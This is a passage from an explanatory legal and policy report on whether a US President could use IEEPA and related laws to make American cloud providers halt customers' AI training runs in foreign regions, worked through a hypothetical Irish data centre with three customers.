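# US emergency orders to suspend cloud workloads in other countries

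## What it means to stop a training run in a foreign cloud region

Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that rent out computing from very large data centres worldwide. Their customers include banks, shops, public bodies and many of the developers who train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American, but each runs data centres in many other countries, and together they hold 57% of the world's hyperscale capacity, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). A government suspension order would require such a provider to stop running a given customer's programs. Whether the United States could issue one for machines in other countries, and how fast those machines would then stop, depends on both law and engineering.

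### Regions, training runs and checkpoints

Cloud providers sell capacity by region. A region is a group of data centres in one area, offered as a single location. The customer picks a region, and the provider's control plane (the software that creates, stops and deletes customers' machines and accounts) sets up machines there. The customer's workload is the programs and data it puts on those machines. Most workloads are ordinary, such as a payroll system or a web shop, but a few are training runs.

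A training run is the continuous computation, lasting days to months, that produces or improves an AI model. The model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. For each batch of examples, the chips calculate how far the model's output is from the target and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. In a large run, thousands of chips share each step and exchange results before the next one begins, so a single fault can halt the entire run. Engineers therefore save checkpoints at intervals, which are copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume.

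Switching off the chips ends the computation, but the customer loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. If the customer keeps a copy of that checkpoint elsewhere and can find comparable chips, the run can resume from there. Checkpoints are small enough to move quickly. A common training method needs about 12 bytes for each parameter, so a checkpoint for a model of 400 billion parameters is roughly five terabytes, which a link of ten gigabits per second could carry to another country in a little over an hour. An order meant to do more than delay a run therefore has to cover the checkpoint as well as the machines.

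### Why a run may sit in a third country

Providers like to run inference, the work of answering queries with a finished model, close to users, because every query travels to a data centre and back and users notice the delay. In a training run, no user is waiting for an instant reply. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training as far less dependent on location, which leaves a developer free to go wherever power, land and permits are easiest to get.

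Data centres are becoming harder to build in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening limits on American construction. Voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 53 of the 54 relevant local ballot measures decided by 20 November 2026, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Other governments try to attract the industry with cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies.

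Some customers also use foreign cloud regions for legal reasons. Many countries require companies to store certain data locally. The United States bars direct sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese companies rent time on those chips in countries that can legally import them, as The Standard's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* explains. A Chinese-owned firm can therefore train a model on an American company's machines in Malaysia or Ireland, where neither company is based.

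### Why a government might want a run stopped

Suppose that officials receive a credible warning that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Each new model would help to build its successor, the gap between generations would shrink, and a government that expected to have a year to prepare for the next model might have only a few months. Halting the largest training runs would give officials time to check whether the warning was right. But if the halt applied only in the United States, a developer could move its checkpoint to the same provider's region in another country and continue training.

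Diplomacy could also lead to an order to stop a training run abroad. After a summit in November 2026, President Donald Trump said that he and China's President Xi Jinping had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no specifics, according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*. If two governments agreed to limit training, each would want to know what the other's companies were running in third countries. A narrower emergency could also prompt an order, such as the discovery that a customer is training on a stolen model.

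Laboratories have already halted training runs voluntarily. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. These cases show that a halt is feasible when the developer is willing, but they do not show what would happen if the developer resisted.

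### The parties to a run, and what an order could attach to

A single training run in a foreign region can involve up to six parties. The US parent company designs the cloud service and usually controls the software that runs it. A local subsidiary employs the technicians on site and may hold the lease or sign the customer's contract. The customer owns the model and decides what the run does. The customer rarely owns the chips; *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, shows that most frontier AI developers use chips owned by others. Yet another company may own the building, since only 60% of hyperscale capacity is in facilities that the hyperscalers built and own, according to Synergy figures reported in *Hyperscalers Make Up Nearly Half of Global Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026). The last party is the host state, the country where the data centre is located,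 whose courts and police are the only ones with power at the site.

Nearly all of these parties could physically stop the run. The customer can end it with a command, the parent company can shut down the machines from another continent, a technician can cut the power, and the landlord or the host state can close the site. The US government can reliably compel only some of them, so much depends on which of four possible targets a US order applies to.

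The United States can give orders to an American parent company wherever the company's machines are. This follows from the nationality principle, under which a state has jurisdiction over its own nationals, including companies. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, discuss it alongside the territorial principle, under which a state governs what happens within its borders. Both can apply to the same chips at once. If the chips are in Ireland, the United States can claim authority over the operator while Ireland claims authority over the site. Richardson and colleagues add that a claim of jurisdiction does not amount to control, which also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states.

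An order could instead apply to property. The customer's contract, prepaid credit and stored files all have value, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, lets a President freeze foreign interests in property.

The chips give the US a separate means of control, because its export controls can continue to apply to American technology after it leaves the country. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

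That leaves the data: the training material, the code and the checkpoints. US law already allows investigators to demand data that an American provider stores abroad. But a provider can hand over a copy while the run continues, so the power to demand data does not obviously include the power to stop the run.

### Three customers in one Irish region

Suppose a US hyperscaler has a cloud region and a local subsidiary in Ireland. Three customers rent capacity in that region, and each is training a model on about 16,000 advanced chips.

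- Customer A is a subsidiary of a company with its headquarters in China.
- Customer B is a US AI developer.
- Customer C is a European company.

Ireland is a natural setting for such a case because Dublin is the only European market among the twenty largest hyperscale locations in Synergy Research Group's August 2026 ranking. Dublin has slipped over the past two years due to local constraints, and 27% of the Irish projects that Richardson and colleagues recorded had met reported setbacks, compared with 12% across all countries.

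Many customers are in Customer A's position, though usually not in Ireland. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing, with Southeast Asia the main concern. Among clusters fit for training the most advanced models, the share is a third, equal to roughly 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI hardware. If A's chips were H100s, its run would use a little over 1% of that total and be about twenty times the size at which the US chip rule of November 2026 starts to require licences.

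Customer B has partial precedents. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *特朗普一句话搅乱硅谷* (2026), lists OpenAI capacity in Norway and Malaysia and a lease that Anthropic signed in September 2026 for a campus in Queensland, Australia, with a planned 2.16 gigawatts. Anthropic intends to use the Queensland site for inference, so the lease is evidence that American developers seek computing abroad, but not that they train their largest models there. Customer C needs less explanation because it is a European firm that uses the nearest large region and may be required to keep its data in Europe.

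The three runs may look identical from inside the data centre, but the US government has very different legal powers over each. A has a Chinese parent, so the government can use the laws written to deal with foreign adversaries. B is an American company, so the government could order it to stop directly, without involving the cloud provider. C is the hard case because its owners, staff and machines are all outside the United States and it has done nothing wrong. Its only connections to American law are the provider and perhaps the chips. In the emergency described above, where the worry is the pace of AI research in general, C's run could matter as much as A's.

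### How much US-run computing lies abroad

There seems to be no direct count of the AI chips that American companies own outside the United States. Published estimates sort the world's chips by owner or by location, but not by both. Epoch AI calculates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its ownership data do not capture every chip. According to the customs records behind Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These figures do not show that the five companies keep almost all their chips at home, because many of the chips in the United States belong to other companies.

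If the second estimate is right that 72% is in the United States and 10% in China, about 18% is everywhere else. Nearly all American-run computing in foreign regions has to fit within that 18%.

Richardson and colleagues come closest to estimating how much foreign data-centre capacity US companies run. They compiled 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, and identified the operator of each where they could. US companies operated only 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, US companies operated 27% by number and 56% by value. Starting from an estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, they added 48% of the remainder and concluded that the US government might have some claim of jurisdiction over about 76% of global computing capacity,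 or 80% of AI computing capacity.

These numbers are rough, as the authors acknowledge. They use investment value as a proxy for computing power, their data stop in the third quarter of 2024, and 36% of the value had no identifiable operator, so the true American share could well be higher. Applying their 56% to the 18% of AI computing outside both the United States and China gives about a tenth of the world total, which is roughly the scale of what a US order to American cloud companies might reach abroad. That is a lot of hardware, but its share of the world total may be shrinking, because the United States took 78% of new AI computing in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures cited in a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

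### Trump's remarks of 20 November 2026

President Trump would like the foreign share to shrink further. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told a White House news conference on 20 November 2026, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He immediately added that they could, but would face "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them", and singled out a proposed data centre in Finland that his administration would not let proceed.

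Trump described no legal instrument for any of this. He gave no details of enforcement and said he had not yet told his officials, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. The Vanguard USA (2026) noted that the White House's summary of the briefing did not explain how a restriction would work either. A tax would ordinarily need Congress, which holds the taxing power under the Constitution, and IBTimes UK pointed out that Trump had not identified any presidential power he meant to use instead. Three days later, Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, still wrote that the president "looks to ban" such projects.

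Trump's remarks were also about construction. BusinessToday's *‘Tremendous tax’* observed that he did not say whether the penalties would extend to existing cloud sites abroad. He did not mention the workloads running in them. A tax on new buildings would not stop the three runs in Ireland. To stop them, the government would need an existing power that covers a company's conduct overseas.

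## What IEEPA lets a President order

IEEPA is the most obvious candidate for such a power. Congress passed it in 1977 to rein in the powers that Presidents had built up under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Presidents had come to use that wartime law in peacetime to freeze foreign assets, restrict exports and tax imports (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2024). The use of IEEPA has since grown too. A President can invoke it without a new vote in Congress, a court warrant or a finding that the target broke a law. But several conditions must all be met, and a training run in Ireland meets some of them more clearly than others.

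### A foreign threat and a declared emergency

IEEPA applies only to an "unusual and extraordinary" threat to the country's security, foreign relations or economy. The threat must also have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". A foreign customer training on a stolen model would easily meet that requirement. A general acceleration of AI research would be harder to fit, because American developers do much of that research and most of the world's AI computing is on American soil. The word "substantial" allows for a threat that is partly domestic, and the President would probably describe the foreign share of the problem, such as developers overseas whom a domestic halt would not bind. In the tariff case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided as *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government argued that no court could review the declaration of an emergency.

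To declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 1621*, the President issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. One executive order can declare the emergency and impose the first measures on the same day.

Sometimes the President can rely on an existing emergency. Casey and colleagues counted 69 emergencies invoking IEEPA up to January 2024, of which 39 were still in effect. One of these, declared in May 2019, concerns technology companies under foreign control. But the President can use IEEPA's powers only to deal with the threat declared in the emergency, so an emergency about Chinese technology companies would not justify stopping a European firm because AI research everywhere was moving too fast. The President would have to declare a new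 emergency to do that.

### The sentence that grants the power

The main grant of power is section 1702(a)(1)(B) of title 50 of the US Code. OpenJurist's *50 U.S.C. § 1702* lists what the President may do under it: investigate, regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit dealings in property. These dealings include holding, using, transferring or exporting property, exercising a right over it, and any transaction that involves it. The President may also block property while an investigation is under way.

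IEEPA limits the dealings an order can cover in two ways. First, they must concern "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". This broad wording does not require the foreign national to be hostile or to have done anything wrong. Second, either the person dealing with the property or the property itself must be subject to US jurisdiction.

In the Irish case the chips and files are outside US territory, so the government would rely on its jurisdiction over the American parent company. The parent is a US person, which in sanctions rules includes companies organised under US law and their foreign branches. IEEPA therefore applies to what the parent does in Dublin as well as in Seattle. An Irish subsidiary would complicate this because it is legally a separate company, so for simplicity this paragraph assumes that the parent provides the service itself.

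Two less prominent powers in the section would help officials who were short of time. The President can demand complete information, under oath, about any transaction the section covers, whether it is finished, under way or still planned. Officials could use this power to ask hyperscalers which customers were training large models. The President can also block property during an investigation, so the government can freeze it before it has finished gathering evidence. Congress added this power in 2001, after the September 11 attacks.

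### Whether rented computing is property

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that writes and enforces US sanctions, has long defined property to include leaseholds, "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and "services of any nature whatsoever". Under that definition, a cloud contract is plainly property, even though a customer who rents 16,000 chips does not own them. A court may not accept the definition, however, and a 2024 ruling cast some doubt on it.

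*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. It pools cryptocurrency deposits from many users and lets each withdraw the same amount to a different address, which hides where the money came from. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds, and OFAC put it on the sanctions list in 2022. Six other users sued, and on 26 November 2024 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them. Judge Don Willett consulted dictionaries from around 1977 and concluded that property means something a person can own. Ownership requires at least some control, and usually the right to keep other people out.

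Nobody had that control over the core programs of Tornado Cash. In 2020 its developers held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed everyone's ability to change or delete at least twenty of them. The programs kept running after OFAC listed them, and the North Korean hackers could still use them. The panel held that such programs were not property and that OFAC had exceeded its authority. It also declined to defer to OFAC's broad definition of property, because the Supreme Court had ruled earlier in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves.

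By the same reasoning, rented computing is property. The customer has an enforceable contract and perhaps prepaid credit, and the provider can lock out strangers and switch the machines off. Willett accepted that people can own rights in contracts and services, but he objected to calling software a contract or a service when nobody was behind it. The law firm BCLP, in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, expects the ruling not to apply where somebody keeps control of a network. A hyperscaler has about as much control over its systems as computing allows, through its control plane.

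Checkpoints are also likely to count as property while the customer keeps them private, because the customer can exclude everyone else from them. A model released for anyone to download is closer to the Tornado Cash case. The government could still freeze the developer's contract and copy of the model, but other people would have copies that nobody could exclude them from using.

### Prohibiting a service and compelling a shutdown

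A suspension order could take either of two forms. The government could ban US persons from supplying computing to a particular customer after noon on a given day. Because the provider supplies computing continuously, it could comply only by stopping the machines. OFAC has used this form to ban some cloud services to Russia. The government could instead order the provider to shut down certain machines, save the latest checkpoint, refuse the customer access to it and confirm by evening that it had done so. The first form relies on IEEPA's power to "prohibit" and the second on its power to "direct and compel".

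IEEPA lets a President both prohibit and compel certain transactions, and the Supreme Court has upheld the use of the power to compel. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it upheld orders that required banks to transfer frozen Iranian assets as part of the settlement that ended the Tehran hostage crisis. The Court also found that IEEPA did not authorise the President to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, though it upheld the suspension on other grounds.

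The verb used in the order matters most for the checkpoint. A ban on service alone stops the computation but may leave the customer free to collect its files, depending on how officials draft it. Blocking goes further by freezing the property, so the provider must hold the checkpoint and may not release it without a licence from OFAC. An order to delete the checkpoint would be harder to defend. IEEPA lets the government take ownership of foreign property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and destroying a customer's work resembles confiscation more than a freeze.

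The Supreme Court most recently interpreted IEEPA's verbs in *Learning Resources*, on 20 February 2026. President Trump had used the power to "regulate" imports to impose tariffs on almost every country. The Court held, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had argued that "regulate" lies between "compel" and "prohibit" and must therefore include milder tools such as tariffs. The majority answered that tariffs differ in kind from everything in that range because they raise revenue, which is a matter for Congress.

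A suspension order raises no revenue. The majority described the nine verbs in the list as distinct actions that a President may take against foreign actors or domestic companies engaged in foreign commerce, and gave prohibiting transactions as an example. The ruling therefore leaves the basis for a suspension order intact and may strengthen it.

Only three justices supported the part of the opinion that might cause the government trouble. Chief Justice John Roberts, with Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, applied the major questions doctrine, under which a President who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorisation from Congress. They counted against the tariffs the fact that no President in half a century had read IEEPA to allow them, and they refused to make an exception for emergencies.

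An order to stop one customer's training run would look much like an ordinary sanction. An order to halt every large training run on American-operated machines abroad would be unprecedented and disrupt one of the world's largest industries, so a challenger would certainly invoke the major questions doctrine. The government would have a better answer than it had on tariffs, because IEEPA's text includes the word "prohibit" but not "tariff". Justice Gorsuch observed that IEEPA permits restrictions on imports more severe than tariffs.

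### Penalties, and how an emergency ends

A hyperscaler that ignored the order would face civil and criminal penalties. After Treasury's adjustment of January 2025, the maximum civil penalty was $377,700 for each violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, a run on 16,000 chips costs about $768,000 a day, so each day of defiance could bring a penalty of roughly $1.5 million. A hyperscaler could afford that, and its executives would worry more about the criminal penalties for a wilful violation, which carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

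Under the statute's text in OpenJurist, nobody is liable in any court for what they do in good faith to comply with an IEEPA order. That would protect a provider from a customer's claim for breach of contract in the United States. An Irish court would apply its own law and might decide differently.

Congress can end an emergency, but only with difficulty. The National Emergencies Act originally let the two chambers do so by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. The Supreme Court then ruled in another case that Congress could not overturn executive action this way. Congress amended the law to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto, so ending an emergency against the President's wishes now takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. An emergency also lapses after a year unless the President renews it, but Presidents routinely do. Casey and colleagues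 found that IEEPA emergencies often last nearly a decade, that the one declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis was still in force, and that Congress had not tried to terminate one until 2023.

A training run lasts weeks or months, so the courts, which can act within days, are a more realistic check than Congress. But they do not always block a measure while they review it. Lower courts found the IEEPA tariffs unlawful in 2025 but suspended their own rulings during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The government may also show a judge classified evidence that the other side never sees.

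### The orders against TikTok and WeChat

The two closest precedents for an order to cut off computing failed in court. On 6 August 2020, President Trump issued two orders under IEEPA, one against TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and one against WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. He left it to the Commerce Department to specify which transactions the orders banned.

Commerce published its list of banned TikTok transactions on 18 September. The first ban would have removed the app from American app stores on 27 September. The other four, due on 12 November, covered internet hosting, content delivery networks (which store copies of videos close to viewers), direct arrangements for carrying the app's internet traffic, and the use of TikTok's code in other software. Commerce emphasised that it was regulating only dealings between businesses, not what users did. The WeChat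 list also included hosting.

No hosting ban ever took effect. An exemption in IEEPA, often called the Berman Amendment after the congressman who sponsored it, stood in the way of the TikTok ban. Congress added the exemption in 1988, after the government had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and broadened it in 1994. It denies the President authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Its listed examples include films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs. An older exemption protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

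Three TikTok creators sued in Philadelphia. Judge Wendy Beetlestone at first refused to intervene, according to *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021), by the creators' law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine. On 30 October she issued a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while a case continues, against all five bans. ASIL Insights (2021) reports that she judged the bans by their effect, despite the claim that they governed only business transactions. They would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with each other and with people abroad, and she did not think anyone could call that effect tangential.

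TikTok's own case went to Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, nine days after the company filed suit. On 7 December, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), he extended the injunction to the hosting ban and the other prohibitions. Nichols used a different test from Beetlestone's, and the difference would matter to anyone drafting a suspension order. Under his reading, a rule regulates information "indirectly" if controlling information is one of the government's goals, even when the rule itself applies to something else. If the effect on information is only a by-product, the rule is lawful.

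He illustrated this with the *New York Times*. The government might be able to shut the newspaper down for smuggling drugs along with its copies, even though that would also stop the news. It could not shut the newspaper down in order to stop the news, or do so indirectly by forbidding paper suppliers or internet hosts to deal with it. Nichols identified the government's goals from the documents officials had relied on for the decision. The two dangers described there were Americans' data flowing to China and Chinese propaganda flowing to Americans. The data and the propaganda were both information, so the bans probably exceeded the President's power.

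Nichols found a second fault under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Commerce had not considered an obvious alternative, waiting to see whether ByteDance would sell TikTok, although it had mentioned a sale in its own memorandum.

The two suits developed very differently, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2020), and the WeChat ruling rested on the Constitution. On 19 September 2020 Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge in San Francisco, halted the bans because WeChat's users had raised serious questions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for the app. President Joe Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on their legality.

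The timetable also helped the plaintiffs. Commerce gave 55 days' notice of the hosting ban, and Judge Beetlestone blocked it 13 days before it was due to take effect. An emergency order to halt a training run might give only a few hours' notice, in which case the machines would stop before any judge had read the court filings.

### Whether model weights and training data are exempt

A customer facing a suspension order would argue that a model is information, because its parameters, or weights, are a file of numbers. The exemption covers information "regardless of format", and its list of examples is expressly not complete. The government would reply that the listed items are things people read, watch or listen to, while weights are a working part of a machine. No appeals court seems to have settled the question.

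Training data are an easier case for the customer because they consist largely of text, photographs and film. An order that forbade anyone to send such material to Ireland would probably fall within IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. But an order could stop a training run without forbidding such transfers. The exemption protects the import and export of information, and a training run is a calculation inside one data centre. The customer could keep its data, and even move them elsewhere, while the run was suspended.

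Treasury's own interpretation would help the government further. Under its regulations, the exemption does not cover materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, or services that assist in creating them. A half-trained model fits that description well, and so does the rental of chips to train it. However, Nichols criticised this regulation in the TikTok case. He thought many restrictions on such services were lawful, but that Treasury was wrong to treat all of them as lawful whatever their purpose.

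The outcome would therefore depend a good deal on the reasons officials gave. They would be aiming at computation if they wrote that they wanted to slow the growth of dangerous capabilities, but would repeat the mistake of 2020 if they wrote that they wanted to keep a model's answers from spreading propaganda. Under Beetlestone's test, the type of workload also matters. Shutting down a chatbot would cut off text that millions of people were receiving across borders, much as the TikTok bans would have cut off videos, whereas an unfinished model has no such audience. Closing the customer's whole account would be riskier than shutting down only the training machines, because the account might also run a news site or an email service.

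The exemption does not cover exports that the government controls on national security grounds under the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress replaced most of that act in 2018 but left the old reference in IEEPA, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the reference carries over to the newer law. If it does, officials could remove certain weights from the exemption by putting them under export control.

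### Measures already aimed at cloud providers

Trump used IEEPA to create a scheme specifically for cloud companies when he signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. The order built on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. It was a response to foreign hackers who were renting American servers under false names and giving them up before investigators could trace them.

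The order required the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. It also allowed the Secretary of Commerce to take "special measures", which prohibit accounts or attach conditions to them. These measures could apply to a particular foreign person or to customers in a country from which many people use American cloud services for cyberattacks. Prohibiting a foreign customer's account is close to ordering a suspension, because a provider that may not maintain an account must stop whatever the account is running.

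Biden added AI to the scheme in October 2023. His Executive Order 14110 required providers to tell the government when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose a threshold, the duty was to cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The Irish runs would not have been covered if their 16,000 chips were H100s, which together would deliver at most about 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training, roughly a sixth of the cluster threshold.

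On 29 January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that combined customer identification, special measures and training reports, but it did not finalize the rule before Biden left office. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed Commerce to require the training reports. His own 2021 order remained, but the rule needed to implement it appears never to have become final. Even a final rule would have limits in an AI emergency, because the special measures are a response to cyberattacks and apply only to foreign persons.

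### How the three customers would fare

Customer A, the subsidiary of a Chinese company, is the easiest target because it is a foreign national with an interest in its cloud contract, and Presidents have already declared emergencies about Chinese technology. OFAC could put A on its sanctions list, which would block the contract, the credit and the checkpoint together. The government could instead forbid US persons to supply A with computing above a certain size. A could sue, as TikTok did, and argue that officials had ignored milder options. It would have a weaker argument than TikTok had under IEEPA's exemption for information, provided that the government restricted only computing.

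Customer C has no tie to any adversary, yet the text of IEEPA covers it almost as well. A European company is a national of a foreign country, and its contract is property in which it has an interest. The legal case is weakest on the threat, because the President would have to explain why an ordinary European firm's training run forms part of an unusual and extraordinary danger. That would probably require a new declaration that described the danger in terms of AI itself. A rule for every foreign customer above a given size would match such a declaration, so it would be easier to defend than an order against C alone, but it would also be closer to the sweeping kind of measure that the major questions doctrine is meant to limit. The diplomatic damage from cutting off a European company might deter a President more than the law would.

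Customer B is harder to reach because it is an American company renting machines from another American company. If no foreigner has an interest in the contract, IEEPA's grant of power does not apply, however serious the emergency. It is also unclear whether a threat posed by an American developer has its source abroad just because the chips are in Ireland. This gap could matter because US developers' systems can be targets, as the June 2026 order that took two of the American developer Anthropic's models offline shows.

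The government would look for a related foreign interest. Foreign investors may own part of B, or foreign clients may have paid in advance for the finished model. The hyperscaler's Irish subsidiary may have signed the contract, and a foreign landlord may own the building. OFAC's regulations cover interests of any nature, direct or indirect, and courts have looked beyond legal title. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to lift a freeze on the assets of an Illinois charity. It reasoned that IEEPA's reach depends on whether foreigners benefit from the property, not on who formally holds it.

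That charity was accused of passing money to terrorists abroad. A foreign shareholder or landlord gives B a much weaker foreign connection. If that connection were enough, nearly everything American companies do overseas would count as foreign property, and the limit Congress wrote into the sentence would exclude very little. The *Van Loon* panel decided only the meaning of "property", not "interest", but a court that read both words the same way would probably require a stronger connection.

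Two other statutes might fill the gap. The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to American companies even when no foreign party is involved. Its first part, titled "Priorities and Allocations" in the U.S. Code (2023), lets the President require a company to put contracts for national defence ahead of its other work. The government could order computing for its own use and displace B from the machines. That would stretch a law meant to boost production, and B could look for chips elsewhere. Biden used the act in 2023 to make American developers report their largest training runs, but not to stop one. Congress must also renew the act periodically, and had set its main powers to expire at the end of September 2025, so any order now would depend on a later extension.

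Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 fits the Irish case even less well. It lets the President close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, and radio facilities during any proclaimed national emergency. But it covers only facilities within US jurisdiction. At most, the President might cut the American end of the links the provider uses to manage its Irish region, and a training run already under way there may not need those links to continue.

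## When the region belongs to a foreign subsidiary

A US order is simplest to apply when the American company itself runs the foreign region and signs its customers' contracts. But European customers usually sign with a European company in the same group. Microsoft and Google use Irish companies, and Amazon Web Services uses one in Luxembourg. Suppose the hyperscaler in the Irish case also has an Irish subsidiary, which has signed the contracts with all three customers, holds the leases and employs the technicians, while engineers in Seattle manage the machines remotely. The US government could address an order to the American parent, the Irish company or both, and an Irish court might then forbid the Irish company to obey.

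### Branches and subsidiaries

A branch is legally part of the company that opened it. A subsidiary is a separate company, usually incorporated where it operates, whose shares the parent owns or controls. The Institut de Droit International (1993), an association of international lawyers, traces this separation to laws written for investors who risked only the capital they put in and had no part in running the business. The parent of a wholly owned subsidiary, however, usually makes the subsidiary's main decisions. Courts in most countries still treat the subsidiary as having its own rights and duties, unless somebody has used it for fraud or it is a mere puppet.

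OFAC generally follows the legal form too. eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), the government's online text of the Iran rules, defines a US person as a citizen, a permanent resident, an American company or its branches, or anyone in the United States. The definition excludes companies organised under foreign law, even those wholly owned by an American company.

A ban on US persons supplying computing to Customer A would therefore bind a Dublin branch directly, but not a Dublin subsidiary. It would also bind individuals, so an American technician living in Dublin would have to stop working on A's machines, while an Irish colleague could continue.

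### The exceptions for Cuba and Iran

Under two embargoes, OFAC does bind foreign subsidiaries. The Cuban rule, set out in eCFR's *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (1985), covers any organisation that Americans own or control, "wherever organized or doing business". Indirect ownership is enough. TURBOFAC's *OFAC Case No. CU 2016 334368 1*, a commentary for sanctions lawyers, describes a Chinese company that OFAC treated as bound because an American firm owned it through a company in the British Virgin Islands.

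The Iran rule, section 560.215 of the sanctions regulations, forbids a foreign entity that a US person owns or controls from knowingly doing business with Iran that would be illegal for the US person. An entity counts as owned or controlled if the US person holds at least half its shares, holds a majority of its board seats, or otherwise controls its actions, policies or staffing. "Knowingly" includes cases where the entity had reason to know. If the subsidiary breaks the rule, the American owner faces the civil penalty, which the government can collect much more easily from a US parent than from a foreign company.

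An emergency order could probably copy either rule, but its legal basis would be less secure than the rule's wording suggests. Before 2012, the Iran rules bound foreign branches but generally not foreign subsidiaries, as TURBOFAC's *OFAC IRAN IFSR 31 CFR 561.202* (2012) notes. Congress then passed a statute on the subject, and OFAC's notice of the change, *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations*, cites both that statute and an executive order. A challenger could argue that the President needed a statute to reach subsidiaries then and would need another for AI.

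The government could cite an older precedent in reply. IEEPA covers dealings by any person "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and does not define the phrase. When President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets in 1979, the regulations defined it to include foreign organisations that Americans owned or controlled, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules. Congress had passed no special statute about Iranian subsidiaries then. But a judge today would interpret the phrase independently, and might doubt that Congress meant it to include companies that other countries regard as their own.

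Officials could avoid the question by ordering only the parent to make its subsidiary suspend the workload. The Institut de Droit International's report avoids calling this kind of order "extraterritorial", because a government usually gives it to a parent company on its own territory. The parent has the legal duty to comply, even though the order also affects the foreign subsidiary.

### How the parent is caught through its own help

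With a ban on facilitation, an order would often not need to bind the subsidiary. Under the Iran regulations, no US person may approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreign person's transaction that the US person could not lawfully carry out. Other sanctions contain the same ban, and CustomsMobile's *Prohibited facilitation* gives nearly identical wording from the regulations that followed Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014. A separate provision bans the export of services, which includes work done in the United States for a sanctioned customer's benefit and work done by US persons anywhere. OFAC writes these provisions into each set of sanctions, so an AI order would need to include them too.

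Suppose it did, and suppose the order banned computing services to Customer C, the European company. C has no contract with the American parent. It pays the Irish subsidiary, whose Irish technicians maintain the chips. But when a group of chips fails at night, an engineer in Seattle moves the work to spare machines, and another engineer there writes the updates for the control plane. Both perform services in the United States that benefit C, so the order would bar them from continuing. A manager at headquarters who approved more capacity for C, or renewed its discount, would be approving a forbidden transaction.

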